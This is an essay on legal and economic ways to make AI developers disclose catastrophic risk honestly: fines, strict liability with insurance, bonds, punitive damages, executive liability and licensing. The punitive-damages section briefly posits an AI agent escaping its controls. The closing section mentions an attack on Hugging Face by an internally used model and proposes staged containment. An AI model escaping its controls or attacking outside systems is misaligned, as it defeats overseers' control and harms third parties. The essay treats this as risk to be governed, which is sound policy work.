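True-ups, penalties and discounts for confessing give a developer a reason to be honest only if it expects that, when an understatement is discovered, it will still have money and somebody will be there to collect it. Audits, whistleblowers and minor incidents may expose an understatement early enough for both to be true. If none of them does, the catastrophe may be the first sign that the declared risk was too low.

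### Why a larger fine stops working

The developer in the running example saves $90 million a year by declaring a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. If only a catastrophe can expose this, the detection probability is at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the honesty condition requires a penalty rate of 999, which means a bill of $90 billion. Letting the authority reopen six years of declarations doesn't reduce this total. The bill needed for each declaration falls to about $15 billion, but a catastrophe would expose all six at once.

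A company with $40 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so a fine of $90 billion deters it no more than a fine of $40 billion. Either fine costs it an average of $40 million a year, less than half of what it saves by understating its risk. *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyse what happens when people or firms can cause more harm than they can pay for.

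The fine would not add to the company's losses, because the victims' claims would already take everything it had. Collecting the fine before the victims were paid would only leave less for them.

The same shortage of assets makes companies less careful. Suppose there is no risk charge, only liability for harm, and the developer can halve its risk with the safety measure that costs $30 million a year. A company that could pay the full $100 billion would save an average of $50 million a year in damages, so it would buy the measure. The company with $40 billion would save only $20 million, so it wouldn't. A company would need at least $60 billion in assets for the measure to pay for itself.

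This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. If courts expected developers to have the measure, the company would buy it, because doing so would free it from liability and save it an average of $40 million a year. Shavell concluded that negligence rules work better against parties who can't pay in full, although MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite when care costs money instead of effort.

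For AI, the choice probably depends more on evidence, because a negligence rule works only if a court can find out how careful the developer was. Alex Tsalidis, in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), calls this "an impossible burden" for victims. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also warn that secrecy about testing makes it hard to assign liability after harm, and propose fuller safety documentation.

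Companies can also make themselves less able to pay. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found signs that American firms had responded to liability for long-term hazards by leaving dangerous work to small companies with few assets. An AI developer could put its riskiest model in a similar subsidiary, or borrow against its data centres, which would give its lenders a claim on them ahead of any victims.

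The calculations so far assume that a court survives the catastrophe. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants whom the law can't reach from defendants who can't pay. A catastrophe could create a different problem, in which everyone knows which company was responsible but no court or authority survives to pursue it. If that happened in half of all catastrophes, the most the company could expect to lose would fall from $40 million a year to $20 million, and the bill needed to deter it would rise to $180 billion. If it happened in nearly all of them, the expected penalty would be close to zero, whatever penalty the law set.

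### Whether a company would gamble with its own destruction

One reply is that developers don't need a penalty, because no sensible company would risk destroying itself. A model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric supports this up to a point. As Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a company's owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets when it fails. If investors value the developer at $500 billion, halving its risk is worth $250 million a year to them, so they would pay $30 million for the safety measure. In the model, a company that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident may even take more care than one that could pay for any damage it caused.

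Fear for its own survival gives a company much more reason to be safe than to be honest, because a false declaration doesn't by itself make a catastrophe more likely. The company could buy a safety measure and then declare a tenth of the remaining risk. The understatement becomes dangerous mainly if the company's managers start to believe it, or if regulators rely on it when deciding which precautions to require.

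In the same model, a company that mainly fears commercial failure takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. Suppose the safety measure delays a release, which adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that the developer loses its market to a rival. The owners' expected loss from the delay is $500 million, twice what they gain from the lower risk of catastrophe. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, since they lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. He cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

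A catastrophe that affected everyone would weaken the motive further. If eight developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that destroyed all eight, a developer that halved its own risk would cut its yearly chance of being destroyed only from about 0.8 to 0.75 percent.

Optimism is harder to correct. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and technology founders tend to be unusually confident. Trout also describes a winner's curse, in which the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. That developer would sincerely declare a low risk, so no penalty for lying would change its answer.

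Limited liability also weakens the motive, as does the hope that a government would rescue a company it considers essential. Trout notes that a rescue is less likely if the disaster turns the public against the industry. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. But it led him to conclude, to his surprise, that racing and optimism matter more than the inability to pay, which his earlier papers had treated as the main problem.

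### Making the sanction arrive earlier

The proposals below all try to impose some cost before the company fails or the courts disappear, but they differ in what someone has to prove first.

| Proposal | When the developer feels it | What has to be shown | If the company is insolvent | If the harm is global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for smaller harms | After a smaller accident | The cause of the accident, and how much worse it could have been | Fails | Works only if a smaller accident came first |
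| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Every year, through the premium | To the insurer, the risk; to a court, cause and damage | Insurer pays up to its limit | Earlier premiums still had an effect |
| Bond paid in advance | When it deposits the money | An understatement, before the bond is due back | Works, because the money is already set aside | Works only for understatements proved earlier |
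| Personal and criminal liability | On prosecution | That the person knew the statement was false | Works | Works only if prosecutors acted earlier |
| Permission only after checks | Before it uses or releases the system | The developer must support its own claims | Works | Works, if the checks were good enough |

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposed charging developers for uninsurable risks when they cause smaller harms that could have been far worse. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. It would leave $60 billion of the damage unpaid, an expected cost to the public of $60 million a year. Suppose it also has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a smaller accident, in which an AI agent escapes its controls and does $50 million of damage. Dividing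 $60 million by 1/20 gives punitive damages of $1.2 billion for each smaller accident. The developer would then pay for the whole risk on average, and would pay while it still had the money.

A risk charge would make this more useful for detecting understatement. A developer that had declared its risk honestly would already have paid for it, so a court could award punitive damages only for undeclared risk. In the running example, the punitive damages would be $90 million divided by 1/20, or $1.8 billion for each escape. An honest developer would owe only the ordinary $50 million.

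Trout has four objections to the proposal. It may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process and would require a major change in American tort law. Smaller accidents that resemble the catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts and juries would estimate the connection between the two inconsistently and without all the available information. Developers would get such a vague signal about what to fix that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

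The constitutional objection is serious but not conclusive. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. A limit of nine times the damages would cap the award for an escape at $450 million, an average cost to the developer of only $22.5 million a year. But in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld an award of $10 million on damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. Weil's argument fits that reasoning well.

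The objection about estimates seems harder to answer. To set the award, a court needs the true probability of a catastrophe, the figure that the developer misreported and the auditors couldn't establish. It also needs to know how often the smaller accidents happen. If their true rate is 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 20, the award for the undeclared risk should be $9 billion, not $1.8 billion. Awards of this size would also give developers a strong reason to hide escapes or settle quietly with the victims. Trout's alternative was the survey-based indemnity fee described earlier.

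### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge a company every year for a loss too large for the company to pay itself. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed making developers strictly and solely liable for catastrophic AI accidents and requiring them to insure against that liability. He would cap the liability to keep premiums affordable, but set the cap well above what the companies could pay. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only lead them to build less. The premium would also make over-optimistic developers pay for risks they didn't believe in.

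*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In the running example, that cover would raise the money available after a catastrophe from $40 billion to $60 billion. The safety measure would then save the developer $20 million in expected losses and $10 million in premiums, just enough to cover its $30 million cost. This works only if the insurer notices the measure and prices it accurately.

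A smaller policy has much less effect. Trout's recommended minimum is about $2 billion of cover. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $2 million a year for a risk of 1 in 1,000 and $200,000 for a risk of 1 in 10,000. Understating the risk would save the developer only $1.8 million a year, so it would have little reason to lie or to reduce the risk. Smaller catastrophes, which are presumably more likely, would increase both premiums.

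In mid-2025, Trout checked whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion bill. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and smaller start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. By September 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. But a valuation consists mostly of expected profits, and a catastrophe could destroy much of it within days. A $100 billion bill would also be far harder to pay.

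Insurers would still rely partly on what developers tell them. In the United States they can often cancel a policy if the customer lied about something important in the application. The threat of cancellation gives the developer a reason to be honest, but cancelling after a catastrophe would leave the victims without a payout. The law could make the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer, although an insolvent developer couldn't repay it. The insurer would therefore have to check the application in advance, much as a tax auditor checks a return.

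Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do this well. They found that cyber insurers struggled to price the risks of individual companies and sometimes supplied lawyers who helped customers keep damaging findings secret. Trout replies that insurers can still charge more for larger operations and refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections. Strict liability should also give companies less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness, since they have to pay anyway.

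Large companies often own a subsidiary, called a captive, that insures only them. Trout would ban developers from using captives to meet the insurance requirement, because a captive has little reason to question its owner's figures. He would also stop insurers from excluding attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons, as existing policies almost always do. If the developers failed to set up a mutual insurer, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover together.

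The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability without requiring insurance or minimum assets. It would apply when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims could collect the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, so several companies' assets might be available. The bill would also make a parent company liable if it managed the development, which would make it harder to avoid liability by using a subsidiary. But a developer with too little money would still be judgment-proof. The bill would generally cap state civil penalties at $5 million per violation, and it doesn't specifically punish false risk estimates.

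Some lawmakers have proposed reducing liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A misleadingly reassuring report might then help a developer avoid liability, unless the law withdrew the protection from developers whose reports proved false.

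### Bonds paid in advance

A developer could deposit money with the authority when it files its declaration, and get it back with interest if the declaration proves accurate. Since 1977, American coal companies have similarly had to post a bond before opening a surface mine, which they recover once they have restored the land. In 1990, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed extending this idea to activities whose environmental damage was uncertain. The company would deposit the estimated cost of the worst possible damage and recover the money as it showed that the damage would not occur.

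Because the authority already holds the money, it doesn't have to find the developer's assets, compete with other creditors or wait for an appeal before it can be sure of payment. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that small oil and gas producers in Texas did less environmental damage, and produced less, after the state required them to provide financial security.

Suppose audits prove three understatements in ten, and the authority returns each bond after one year. If the authority kept the whole bond after proving an understatement, a $300 million bond would remove the gain from evading $90 million. But if the developer could earn 15 percent on the money elsewhere and the authority paid 5 percent, the bond would cost even an honest developer $30 million a year, a large addition to a $100 million charge. Holding each bond for longer would give auditors more time to find an understatement, but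 the developer would have to post another bond with each new declaration before getting the old one back.

A bond lets the authority collect a penalty, but it does not make the understatement easier to prove. If only a catastrophe could expose the understatement, the bond would have to be $90 billion. The authority should return a bond only after the developer passes specific checks, such as an independent repeat of its safeguard tests, and not simply because nothing has gone wrong.

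Bonds would also exclude some honest companies. A start-up with $200 million in assets couldn't deposit $300 million, although a specialist firm might inspect the start-up and guarantee the bond for a fee. Shavell (2005) studied requirements that people hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before taking part in a risky activity. Without such requirements, people with too few assets take part too readily. But an asset requirement can keep out careful people along with careless ones, and Trout adds that it could push companies near the minimum closer to failure.

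### Personal and criminal liability

A court can send a company's executives to prison even if the company is bankrupt. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20. A law on AI risk could require the chief executive to certify the company's declaration under similar penalties.

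An executive who owns 1 percent of the company gains about $19 million from the understatement through her bonus and the rise in her shares. If auditors prove three in ten understatements and can show that one in three of those was deliberate, she has a 10 percent chance of conviction. To be deterred, she would have to regard a conviction as at least as bad as losing $189 million. Someone who is already rich may well feel that way about several years in prison, and insurance can't spare her from serving them.

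Prosecutors would need strong evidence to convict an executive of understating a risk. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a West Virginia coal mine in 2010, prosecutors charged Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, with conspiring to break safety rules and with misleading regulators and investors about the company's safety record. In 2015 a jury convicted him of the conspiracy, a misdemeanour, but acquitted him of the other charges, and he received a one-year sentence. An executive who declared a risk of 1 in 10,000 could defend herself more easily by saying that she believed the figure. To disprove that, prosecutors would need something like the board paper with the higher figure, or proof that she had changed a test result.

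The signer could also protect herself by avoiding bad news. A law can reduce this problem by requiring her to certify that she asked the safety team for its estimates and attached any that were higher than the declared one. If she signed without asking, prosecutors could prove the certification false without proving what she thought the true risk was. The law should also protect staff who gave honest estimates, because she might otherwise blame them.

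The Future of Life Institute's model bill also extends liability beyond the company. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls one through day-to-day authority over developing, testing or releasing AI models, so a founder who ran the company might owe damages personally, while directors and investors without that authority would not. But a founder with $10 billion would increase the money available to victims of the $100 billion catastrophe only from $40 billion to $50 billion. The liability would also depend on harm, so it would not penalise a false statement that had not yet harmed anyone.

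### Refusing permission until someone has checked

A licensing authority can refuse to let a developer proceed, so it doesn't need to collect a penalty. The Center for AI Policy published a model law in 2025 under which independent auditors would certify a system's safeguards. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand further safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy the system. The developer, which has the evidence, would bear the burden of proof.

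Delay can be an effective penalty even for a company with few assets. If the checks catch 30% of false claims, and the developer with $10 billion in annual sales loses 11 days of business after a refusal, a false claim loses it an average of about $90 million in sales, as much as it saved by understating its risk. The delay would have to be longer for the developer to lose the same amount in profit.

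However, a permit can make lying much more tempting. Suppose the authority licenses systems with a risk of 1 in 10,000 but refuses those with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Understating the risk could then gain the developer the full value of the product, not just $90 million. If the checks miss seven false claims in ten, the developer gains by lying and can expect to get its permit most of the time. The authority therefore needs a high chance of proving false claims that affect its decision, and a penalty for them beyond refusing the permit. Checks also delay honest developers, who will press for quick decisions, and the authority may find it hard to keep refusing a popular product when nothing has yet gone wrong.

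A deployment permit may also come too late. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI was using internally, before any public release. To prevent a similar accident, the authority would have to check a system before the developer gave it tools or internet access inside the company. Few test results would exist at that stage, so the authority would have to grant permission in steps. It could first allow the developer to run the system in isolation, then with limited tools, and require new tests before each step.
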